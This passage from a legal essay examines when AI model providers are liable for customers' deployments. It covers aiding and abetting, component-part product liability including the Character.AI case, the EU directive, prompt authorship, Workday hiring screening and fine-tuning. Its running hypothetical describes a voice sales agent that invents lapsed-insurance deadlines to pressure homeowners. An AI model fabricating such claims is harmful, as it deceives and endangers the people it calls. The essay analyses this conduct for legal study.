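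No court reviewed the settlement or its cancellation, and a later commission could read the doctrine more broadly. As the agency describes it, though, "reason to know" is easier to prove than wilful blindness, because it doesn't require deliberate avoidance. The agency also treated the customer as the author of whatever Rytr's tool wrote, which fits poorly with the later reasoning in Bouck. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the homeowners couldn't sue under it.

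### An engineer's work as evidence

General access looks much like the service in Taamneh, because the provider treats the roofing firm like any other customer. A provider's engineer who spends months working for the firm gives it the kind of special treatment the Court found missing in that case. Halberstam's six factors help clarify the difference.

| Factor | General access | An engineer at the roofing firm |
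|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Fraud by phone | Fraud by phone |
| Amount of help | The standard model and tools | A system built around this firm's calls |
| Presence | None | The engineer may be in the office while the calls go out |
| Relationship | Arm's length | Close, perhaps with daily contact |
| State of mind | Awareness that some customers are dishonest | Whatever the engineer read, heard or deliberately avoided |
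| Duration | As long as the account stays open, with little human attention | Months of active work |

Sending an engineer makes the amount of help, the provider's presence, its relationship with the customer and the duration of the help all count more heavily against the provider. Under Taamneh, a court could also infer conscious participation from weaker evidence of what the provider knew, because the help is so close. The provider could not easily argue that the engineer never told head office, since the law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company.

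But the engineer's presence doesn't prove they knew about the lie. Someone who connects the agent to the firm's calendar may never read its opening line or hear a call. Honest firms buy the same help, so a court that inferred guilt from closeness alone would penalise providers for ordinary service. The homeowners would need messages, test results or transcripts showing what the engineer had seen. They should also be able to connect the engineer's work with the fraud, and improving the script that contains the lie is much better evidence of that than fixing the calendar.

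Timing also matters, because Halberstam requires the helper to be aware when giving the help. Suppose the agent makes up the line about lapsed insurance by itself and uses it throughout the first week. The engineer reads the transcripts that weekend and tells the manager, who likes the number of bookings and decides to keep the line. From then on the manager is knowingly deceiving people, so the misaligned deployment has become a fraud. If the engineer keeps tuning the agent for the second week, the homeowners called that week have a strong claim that the provider knowingly assisted. Those called in the first week would need another claim, such as negligence.

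A provider without an engineer involved might learn the same thing from a complaint and do nothing. It would cite Taamneh to argue that it had merely failed to stop a customer. The homeowners could answer that the provider's model was still generating and speaking the lie on every call, which is more active than leaving a terrorist group's post online. Courts have not settled which description fits.

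In Cisco v. Doe, members of the Falun Gong religious movement sued the networking company Cisco over China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system. According to Oyez, they alleged that Cisco had designed, developed and optimised the technology, and had tailored its marketing to the persecution of their movement. Cisco says it doesn't customise products to facilitate repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. The Ninth Circuit had allowed the aiding-and-abetting claims, but the Supreme Court reversed on 23 June 2026, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) reports. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* explains that neither statute in the case lets private plaintiffs sue for aiding and abetting. The justices therefore didn't need to decide whether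 customised work of the kind alleged would have been enough for liability.

Customised work also differs from a "tailored" service in Cox, which counts a service as tailored only if it has no substantial lawful use. When an engineer adapts an agent to the roofing firm's prices, calendar and accent, the firm can still use all of it honestly. No general-purpose model comes close to meeting Cox's definition.

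The result could change if a court looked at the part the engineer built instead of the whole model. Patent law already takes a similar approach to components that the seller knows are specially made or adapted for an infringing use. By that reasoning, the model and the calendar connection would be harmless. But the engineer might also add a feature with no obvious honest use, such as one that waits for a homeowner to decline an inspection, then makes up a date on which their insurance lapsed and reads it to them.

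## Designing the customer's system and writing its prompts

An engineer trying to build a good sales agent is much more likely to build one that hurts people by accident than to knowingly add a feature that makes up insurance dates. In that case the provider hasn't knowingly assisted a fraud, but product liability law doesn't require such knowledge. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. When several companies contributed to the product, the court must also decide which of them is responsible for its design.

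### The rule for makers of parts

American courts faced this problem with truck seats and factory machines long before AI. Their usual answer appears in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1997 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. A supplier is liable for harm to people or property in two situations:

1. Its component is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
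2. Its component is sound, but the supplier substantially participates in integrating it into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

"Harm to people or property" leaves out most purely financial losses. A homeowner who only paid for needless repairs would usually need a claim other than product liability, such as fraud or negligence. But if the agent tells a homeowner that his insurance has lapsed and that he can restore it by sending photographs of his roof before six o'clock, and he climbs up, falls and breaks his leg, he could at least try to bring a product liability claim.

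The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) illustrates the rule. McArthur Davis worked on a line of Komatsu presses that stamped parts for microwave ovens. Each press had a light beam in front that stopped the line if a hand broke it. Another supplier, Orii, had drawn the line's layout to the factory owner's specifications. The layout put a robot where it would constantly break the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. Davis reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Orii settled with him. The trial judge ruled for Komatsu, although a Komatsu technician had installed the presses. Federal appeal judges then asked the Tennessee court whether state law protected makers of sound parts. The court adopted section 5 and noted that every court to face the question had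 accepted some version of the rule.

Without such a rule, a supplier would have to hire experts in each customer's trade to check products it had no part in designing. A model provider would need to understand roofing, banking and medicine before it could safely sell access to anyone. This is a good reason to protect a provider that supplies only the model, but a much weaker one once the provider has sent an engineer to learn the customer's business.

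The Restatement's official comments explain what counts as substantial participation. The middle column of the table applies them to the roofing firm.

| What the supplier does | With a voice agent | Substantial participation? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a component to the buyer's specifications | Supplies a voice with the accent and speed the firm ordered | No |
| Gives technical services or advice about the component | Explains why the agent pauses before it answers | Not by itself |
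| Designs a component to work specifically in this product | Builds an agent around this firm's sales calls | It can be |
| Helps to change the product's design so that the component fits | Reorganises the firm's booking process around the model | It can be |
| Helps to decide which component suits the product best | Chooses the firm's model and tools | It can be, if the role is substantial |

A supplier can know a customer's plans without participating in them. In Kellar v. Inductotherm, a case the Supreme Court of Tennessee discussed, a furnace supplier knew how the buyer meant to install its furnace but hadn't designed the installation, which left an open pit. A worker fell in, and the judge set aside a jury's verdict against the supplier. In Zaza v. Marquess & Nell, a metalworking firm built a tank to plans that called for holes where safety devices would go, but nobody fitted the devices.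 *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article in favour of section 5, reports that the court held that fitting them wasn't the firm's responsibility.

The article also describes exceptions. A supplier may be liable if it knows much more than the manufacturer about the danger of a particular use, or if it builds a part to a design it knows is unreasonably dangerous. Law professor David Fischer (2002) warned that the cases "often appear confused and contradictory" on the surface, so neither side can rely too confidently on these categories.

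### Google's part in Character.AI

A Florida judge applied section 5 to a chatbot in 2025. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google.

Garcia alleged that the founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The founders began work on their own company before they left Google in 2021, and the complaint suggested that they had invented and first built the app's underlying model at Google. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing, including specialised processors, in return for a note convertible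 into shares. In August 2024, after Setzer's death, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the component claim against Google proceed. She first considered whether Google had supplied a component. The founders' use of technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough, but Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.

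On participation, Conway relied mainly on the cloud partnership. According to the complaint, the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors. Conway called this considerable involvement and contrasted it with Bearint v. Johnson Controls, in which a seat maker had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case thought such collaboration insufficient because most parts have to work inside a finished product.

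The ruling is least convincing where it relies on the app's need for Google's processors. The app also needs electricity, but the power company didn't take part in its design. If supplying a necessary component were enough, every model provider would substantially participate in all its customers' deployments, since none of them works without a model. The seat maker in Bearint arguably did more design work than Google did by renting out processors. Google's alleged contribution of technology to the app's design is a better basis for the claim, because it concerns how the app came to behave as it did.

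Conway also held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions in it. Garcia could therefore complain that the app didn't check users' ages and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The homeowner who fell would have to frame his claim the same way. He would do better to argue that the firm had deployed an agent designed to give reasons without any facts to base them on than to sue over the sentence about his insurance.

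The judge also declined to dismiss a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company. She distinguished Google's services from those in Taamneh because Google had allegedly made its services available only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to this company's needs.

Google denied all of this. Its spokesperson said that Google did not create, design or run the app or "any component part of it", as Brittain reported for Reuters. Conway held only that Garcia had alleged enough for the case to continue, but some later summaries make the ruling sound more final. For example, Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) write in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models.

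No jury considered Google's role, because in January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. The terms are secret, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Critics of section 5 worry about victims in this position, who may collect nothing from the maker of the finished product and have no claim against the supplier of a sound part.

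### The EU's new directive

The European Union states its rules more explicitly in the 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

American judges still have to ask whether an AI system is a product. Software is a product under the new directive, even if customers reach it only through the cloud, and the preamble specifically includes AI systems. A component can also be intangible. If a German roofing firm built the voice agent for its own use, the firm would count as the agent's manufacturer and the model provider as the manufacturer of a component.

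Article 8 makes both the provider and the firm liable if the firm integrated a defective model, or agreed to its integration, and the model made the agent defective. The injured person can claim the whole sum from either. Under Article 11, the provider is exempt if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the firm's instructions. It can't rely on the model having been sound when sold if it later introduced the defect through an update. This is important for AI because providers often replace or adjust a model while customers are using it.

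The directive has no equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation, so supplying a sound component doesn't by itself make the provider liable. But it treats anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product" as a manufacturer. A provider whose engineers build most of the agent might therefore be liable as a maker of the agent itself, and the defence for component makers would no longer help it.

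Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and national law can't cap it. As in the United States, an indemnity can still shift the cost from one company to the other.

The homeowners who lost only money would get nothing under this directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but under its preamble, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. Information is also not a product under the preamble. In 2021, under the old directive, the CJEU held that a newspaper was not defective just because it had printed wrong health advice. A provider would probably argue that a false insurance deadline is also just information. The homeowner could answer that the deadline came from a program that malfunctioned while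 running and that, according to the preamble, software can cause damage through its execution. The homeowner's argument seems better, because nobody had written the false deadline down before the agent spoke it, but the answer isn't clear from the text.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left in assigning responsibility along the chain from model to user. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. For now, claims over purely financial losses depend mostly on national law.

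### What a prompt does

A provider can supply the same model to many customers, and each can end up with a different agent. Before each reply, the customer's software assembles one long text, and the model bases its answer on everything in it. Three things the designer controls strongly influence the result.

The system prompt comes first and gives the agent its role, aim and limits. Providers train their models to give it more weight than what the person on the phone says, but it only makes some behaviour more likely. An agent told never to mention insurance will usually comply, but may still talk about it when a homeowner asks directly.

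Retrieved data are passages that the software looks up and inserts into the text, such as hail reports for the homeowner's street. A model given the right document will usually rely on it. If the prompt calls for a fact that no document contains, the model may make one up.

Tool permissions determine what the agent can do besides talk. The model outputs a request for an action, such as sending a text message, and ordinary software carries it out or refuses. These limits are much firmer than instructions in a prompt. An agent without a payment tool can't charge anyone's card, whatever the model outputs.

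Still, writing a prompt does not make its author responsible for everything the system does. Character.AI let users create characters by writing a name, a description and a definition. According to Garcia's complaint, those characters still relied primarily on the company's programming and training data. A court would likewise need to ask whether a harmful reply came mostly from the prompt or from the underlying model.

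### The same prompt from four authors

Suppose the roofing firm's prompt includes the instructions "Book as many free roof inspections as you can. If someone hesitates, give them a specific reason why waiting will cost them money." The agent has access only to the firm's calendar, so it doesn't have the facts it needs to follow the second instruction, and it sometimes makes up an insurance deadline.

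An expert could run 1,000 simulated calls with that sentence and 1,000 without it. If the agent invents a deadline 40 times with the sentence and once without it, the main problem is how the firm used the model. If it invents one about 40 times in both tests, the model looks defective, and the provider may be liable no matter who wrote the prompt. The four versions below assume the first result.

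The provider advises in a guide on its website that sales agents do better when they give specific reasons, and the manager writes the sentence after reading it. The guide is general advice about a component, and the provider had no part in designing the firm's agent, so it hasn't substantially participated. It could still be liable, because a component can be defective if it comes with poor instructions. A provider that recommends giving specific reasons should also tell customers to supply the facts.

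**A reusable template.** The provider offers a ready-made prompt for home repair companies that contains both sentences, and the manager only fills in the firm's name and opening hours. The provider hasn't worked on this particular agent, but the template, like the model, is a component it supplied, and a much narrower one. *The Buck Stops Here*, citing Fischer, notes that courts have traditionally held suppliers liable for parts with only one use. The homeowner's better claim is that the template is defective, since it puts the same danger in the agent of every contractor who uses it.

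**An engineer's review.** The manager writes the draft and the provider's engineer spends an afternoon reviewing it. Correcting the date format is technical advice. So is warning that the agent will make things up without hail reports, and if the manager ignores the warning, it would be strong evidence in the provider's favor. But suppose the manager had written only "give them a reason to book", and the engineer replaced it with the sentence about waiting because the original got too few bookings. The provider has now changed the part of the product's design that led to the fall. Its participation probably becomes substantial here, even though it changed only one sentence, because the importance of the change seems a better measure than its length.

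The case is harder if the engineer reads the dangerous sentence and says nothing. Staying silent does not count as participation, and the furnace supplier in Kellar also knew its buyer's plans. But the engineer knows that models invent facts, and a roofer can't be expected to know that. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article that applies the law on component suppliers to AI, suggests that courts should consider the parties' relative expertise and whether the supplier should have foreseen the risk. Both factors count against the provider here. If the firm had paid for a safety review and relied on it, the homeowner might also have a negligence claim over the careless review.

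The provider's engineer chooses the model, writes the whole prompt and connects the calendar, but leaves out the hail reports because connecting them would delay the launch. The engineer also lets the agent send text messages and call back people who said no. The manager watches a demonstration and approves the system. This is substantial participation on almost any reading, since the provider has decided the agent's goals, what information it has and what it may do. The manager's approval doesn't change much, because a roofer watching a demonstration can tell whether the agent sounds polite, but not that it invents a deadline in one call out of 25.

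Giving the agent more tools can make the same false statement more dangerous. If the agent is allowed to send texts, it can follow the call with a written deadline and a link for uploading photographs, which makes somebody more likely to climb onto a roof.

The prompt's version history would probably be the most useful evidence, because it can show who wrote the sentence and when. The homeowner's lawyers would also want the contract's description of the work, any test results, the messages about low bookings and a record of who could change the agent's permissions. A provider's advertising may also matter. If a provider advertised engineers who design, build, test and deploy customers' systems, as OpenAI does, its claim to have given only technical advice would be harder to defend. If a separate deployment company employed the engineer, the homeowner would also have to show why that company's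 work should count as the provider's.

The history could equally clear the provider. If the engineer's draft told the agent to use only facts from the hail reports, and the manager deleted that line a month later, the danger came from a change the provider had no part in.

### Whether the rule punishes careful providers

Providers can object that this rule discourages them from helping the customers who need help most. Suppose the manager's own draft would have produced 120 invented deadlines in 3,000 calls, and the engineer's rewritten version produces 30, sparing 90 homeowners a false warning. If one of the other 30 falls off his roof, the provider is in a worse legal position than if it had let the manager launch his own draft. Section 5 requires the provider to participate in the integration and the integration to cause the defect, but it doesn't clearly require the provider's contribution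 to have made things worse. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, argues more broadly that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm.

The objection is partly right, but the engineer's involvement doesn't make the provider liable unless the agent is also defective. In many American states, someone who claims that a product's design is defective has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. If 30 false deadlines were the best anyone could reasonably achieve, the agent might not be defective. But if the engineer could have reduced them to three by deleting one sentence, and kept it because it brought in bookings, it is hard to see why the provider should be excused because an earlier draft was worse. The firm may also have stopped checking the agent because it trusted the engineer.

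A provider can explain the risk, offer tests that customers run themselves, and train the model not to invent deadlines for anyone, all without designing the customer's product. A provider that stays uninvolved may still be liable if it knows of a danger its customers can't see and fails to warn them.

Some discouragement would remain, because an engineer who sees what is wrong with a prompt will often want to fix it, not just write a memo. A court could reduce the problem by treating changes that only restrict the agent, such as a ban on mentioning insurance, as technical advice. That wouldn't work for every precaution, because a ban on discussing safety, which an engineer might add to prevent bad advice, could also stop the agent from telling a homeowner to stay off his roof.

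## Making decisions in the customer's place

A provider can share responsibility for a decision without having written a prompt for the customer or sent it an engineer. This can happen when a customer delegates to a vendor a decision that it would otherwise make itself. Delegating a decision is different from getting help with it. An engineer who spends months building a system that sorts job applications by the employer's own rules has helped a great deal, but the employer still decides whom to interview. A vendor that sells one standard product to thousands of employers may have given none of them special help, yet its software may determine who gets an interview at each one.

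American courts have discussed this mostly in employment cases, because the main federal laws against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer.

### The applicant who sued the software company

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that he was rejected every time. One job at Hewlett Packard had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers.

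Mobley alleged that Workday's tools were trained on biased data and screened people out by race, age and disability. The software could have inferred his race and age from his CV, which listed a degree from a historically Black college and the year he graduated, 1995. Many of the jobs also required a test that, he said, people with depression were likely to do worse on.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let the main claims in his second go ahead that July (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency, which the same laws cover. Lin rejected this because an agency finds workers for employers, whereas Mobley had found the vacancies himself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws,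 had sided with Mobley on this point, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

Lin accepted his other argument, that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that if an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to an outside company, that company can itself be liable. In one of those cases, a company ran a pension plan using tables that led to lower payments for women. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from people doing the same job.

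The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* didn't think every software company was an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in choosing whom to hire. According to the complaint, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way" and was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

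Lin also worried that nobody might be liable otherwise. She imagined a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they wouldn't be discriminating intentionally, and the vendor would escape liability if the law didn't cover it. This is a good argument about intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims because he hadn't shown that Workday intended the result. The claims she kept allege disparate impact, meaning a practice excludes a protected group at a much higher rate, whatever anyone intended. An employer can be liable for that without knowing how its vendor's tool works.

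A better reason for letting applicants sue the vendor over disparate impact is that the pattern may be visible only across the vendor's customers. Each employer rejected Mobley once or a few times, which proves very little, but Lin called Workday the "common denominator" of more than 100 rejections.

### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other people to join his age discrimination claim. The group covers people nationwide aged forty and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI didn't recommend. The order was preliminary, and its standard was about as lenient as the one for a motion to dismiss. Workday had warned that the group might be enormous, since its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications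 through its software in that period.

Workday also argued that the group had no members, because its software recommends nobody. But its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" score could amount to denying a recommendation. The group excludes anyone whom the software sorted only by criteria the employer had chosen, and Workday can still try to prove that its AI does only that. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin extended the group in July 2025 to applicants scored by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

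The June 2026 ruling concerned California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own actions on an employer's behalf. The law could also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters.

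Two years earlier, Mobley had claimed under the same California law that Workday aided its customers' discrimination. That claim failed because he hadn't named an employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew about it. The agent theory requires neither, so a vendor can be liable for its own part in the decision even if it knows nothing of any customer's wrongdoing.

The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. It also says the plaintiffs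 report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

That comparison would matter if it covered all applicants and showed that older people did equally badly with and without the AI. But the plaintiffs are people whom employers rejected, and most job applications fail anyway, so their accounts can't show much either way. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether Workday is liable.

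Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday calls the claims false and says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs can't easily check this because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood.

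### Whether "agent" can mean a software vendor

In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. In January 2025, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Workday has used Loper Bright to argue that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported. The same reasoning might seem to weaken the agent theory, which the EEOC had also supported.

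Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) that it doesn't. Lin relied on the words of the statutes, which cover "any agent" without defining the term. The Supreme Court held in Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden (1992) that an undefined legal term normally keeps the meaning judges have given it over time. Chang takes that meaning from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control.

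Control is the difficult part, because an employer can't see or direct how a vendor's model weighs an application. A vendor could argue that this makes it an independent contractor, not an agent. Chang answers that the employer keeps the right to control the vendor, even if it seldom uses that right, because it can switch features off, overrule individual results or end the contract. The Restatement also allows an agent to exercise professional judgment that the client has no right to control.

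This answer is sound but incomplete, because customers can switch off or cancel almost any software. If that is enough control, the requirement excludes hardly anyone, and the test depends entirely on what the customer delegated.

Lin's reasoning also contains a tension. In Miller v. Maxwell's (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable as their employer's agents, partly because the employer is already liable and can control them. Lin distinguished Workday partly because its customers allegedly didn't control it tightly. The plaintiffs therefore need customers to control Workday enough to make it an agent, but not so much that suing it would be redundant. Both can be true if customers have a right to control Workday that they rarely use, though an appeals court may not be persuaded. Workday also argues that "any agent" makes employers liable for their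 agents without making the agents themselves liable. Lin thought Workday had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong anyway.

Vendors can object that such liability would cripple their industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies have operated under it for decades, and that vendors can divide the cost with customers by contract. California has adopted the broader reading. Since October 2025, its regulations have defined an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional function on its behalf, even through an automated system. Chang counts Judge Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers as three independent drafters whose agreement supports the theory. The lawyers shouldn't count, since they were arguing for their clients, and the regulators may not have been independent, since they finished their text after Lin had ruled. But the regulation is still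 a strong argument in cases under California law.

### Three ways to screen the same applicants

Suppose the roofing firm has 40 employees, enough for the federal laws to apply, and wants to hire ten salespeople after the hailstorm. It receives 400 applications, 300 from men and 100 from women.

In one version, the manager asks for a driving licence and two years in sales, and decides to interview everyone who has both. The software finds those people. Even if the requirements exclude more women than men, the firm made the decision, and the vendor's responsibility is like that of a company that makes spreadsheet software.

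In another, the manager enters the same two requirements, but the vendor's software scores each application and hides everyone below 70. The vendor chose both the scoring method and the cut-off. If 150 men and 25 women pass, the women's pass rate is 25%, half the men's. The four-fifths test, a common rule of thumb, treats a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. On Lin's reasoning, the vendor could well be the firm's agent, because its software determines which applicants the manager sees. If the manager studied the results and lowered the cut-off to 50, the firm would take back part of the decision, but the vendor's scoring would still affect who passed.

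In the last version, the manager uses no recruiting software and gives the 400 applications to a general-purpose model with the instruction "find the best people". The instruction doesn't define "best", so the model's training largely determines whom it picks. This is even further from applying criteria by rote than the vendor's scoring was. If discretion were all that mattered, the model's provider would be a more obvious agent than the recruiting vendor.

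That would be a strange result, because the provider agreed to answer requests, not to choose roofing salespeople, and may not know that anyone is using its model to hire. A customer could also transfer more responsibility to the provider just by writing a vaguer prompt. Chang excludes companies that publish a model for others to run themselves, because no contract delegates the hiring to them. Chang also cites Walters v. OpenAI, a 2025 defamation case that OpenAI won. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within about ninety minutes that the answer was false, so in Chang's view he remained the decision-maker.

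A provider that runs the model for its customers is harder to classify. It has a contract with the roofing firm, and every application passes through its machines. Mobley doesn't settle whether such a provider is responsible, since Workday sold its tools specifically for hiring. The most sensible test is whether the customer gave up the decision and the provider took it on. The manager gave it up by asking for "the best people", but a provider that offers only general access hasn't taken it on, so the firm that configured the model should be responsible.

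A model provider takes on a customer's hiring decision if it advertises a recruiting agent that picks candidates, or if its engineer turns the customer's request for "the best people" into a scoring rule and a cut-off. If another company builds a recruiting product on the model, that company takes on the decision, and the provider normally doesn't.

Under this approach, rejected applicants could still sue the roofing firm, because employers can't escape these laws by handing hiring to someone else. The drawback is that if the same model ranked women too low at a thousand small firms, none of those firms would have enough applicants to notice, and only the provider could correct the model for all of them.

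### When a person has the final say

According to HR Dive, Workday says its customers keep full control of hiring and that it designs its tools around human oversight. Lin's 2025 order suggests that these points alone won't defeat the claim, because software can take part in a decision that a person completes.

Chang proposes asking how much weight the recommendation carries in practice. If recruiters may override it but almost never do, it works like an automatic rejection. Chang compares this with Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that a biased supervisor's act can still be the legal cause of a dismissal when someone else makes the final decision.

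Suppose the tool ranks all 400 applicants, and the roofing manager reads the top 40 applications and picks ten people. The manager has chosen everyone the firm hires, but the ranking alone ruled out the other 360 applicants, because nobody read their applications. The ranking would matter much less if the manager read every application before seeing the tool's scores.

Counting how often a reviewer overrules the tool can be misleading, because a careful reviewer might agree with a good tool. A more informative test would be for the manager to judge 50 low-scoring applications without the scores, and for a colleague with similar standards to then judge the same applications with the scores visible. If the manager would interview 15 of the applicants and the colleague none, the scores are probably determining who gets interviewed.

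A reviewer also needs enough information to spot a mistake. The journalist in Walters could check what ChatGPT had told him. A manager who sees only "low" beside a name can't tell whether the tool penalised a gap in employment caused by medical leave, which is one of the plaintiffs' allegations about Workday's tools.

Some plaintiffs avoid the question of who made the decision. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under consumer-reporting laws, including the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. These laws regulate companies that compile reports about people, so a vendor can be liable even if the employer makes the decision alone. Chang thinks the applicants chose this route because Eightfold has less influence on the final decision than Workday does.

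Under the agent theory, close supervision by the customer makes the vendor look more like an agent, because the customer is exercising control, but it also suggests that the customer never delegated the decision. The second point should usually matter more, since Lin's reason for holding vendors liable was that employers had delegated the decision to them. But the supervision has to happen in practice. A contract may require a recruiter to review every application, but if the vendor's own records show that recruiters almost never open the ones its software scores as "low", the clause is poor evidence that a person made the decision.

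## Fine-tuning a model for a customer

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. A court can read a system prompt and find an instruction for an agent to frighten people, but nobody can look through the weights and identify the ones that made an agent lie. If a fine-tuned model hurts someone, the dispute will therefore mostly be about who did what during the fine-tuning.

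Suppose the roofing manager thinks his voice agent sounds wooden and wants it to talk like his best salesman. He has the model tuned on 2,000 transcripts of calls in which the salesman booked an inspection. In 200 of them, all to a suburb called Oakfield, the salesman warned people that their insurance had lapsed. An insurer had just pulled out of Oakfield and he had a list of the homes it had dropped, so the warnings were true, as was everything else in the transcripts. By the time the new agent starts calling, nearly everyone in Oakfield has bought new insurance. The agent still tells them that their insurance has lapsed, although nobody intended it to.

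### Who controls each step

In hosted tuning, the training runs on the provider's computers. Each example in the customer's file pairs something a homeowner said with the reply the agent should give. The provider's software has the model predict each reply, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that reply more likely, often going through the file several times. Some services keep the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, a method called LoRA. The tuned version stays on the provider's servers, and the customer sends requests to it the same way as to the original.

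Some customers use a provider's fine-tuning service by themselves, and others pay the provider's staff to manage the job. A customer can also download an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the weights, and train it on its own computers. The table shows a typical division of the work, though services differ.

| Step | Self-service tuning | Managed tuning | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
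| Choosing the goal | Customer | Customer, with advice from the provider's staff | Customer |
| Supplying examples | Customer | Customer supplies records, and the staff select or rewrite them | Customer |
| Screening examples | Mostly the provider's software | Both | Customer, if anyone |
| Setting the training | Provider, apart from a few settings | Provider | Customer |
| Testing | Customer, though the provider may run safety tests | Both | Customer |
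| Release | Customer launches, but the provider can switch the model off | Both | Customer |
| Updates | Provider decides when to retire the original model | Provider, usually after talking to the customer | Customer, who can keep the old version for ever |

In self-service tuning, the manager knows about the insurer and the list but may not know how a model learns from examples. The provider does understand this, but its software can check only the file. A screen for threats, hate speech or instructions for crime would probably pass 200 polite and accurate remarks about insurance. In managed tuning, an employee of the provider reads the transcripts and can ask how the salesman knew whose cover had lapsed.

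### Narrow training with broad effects

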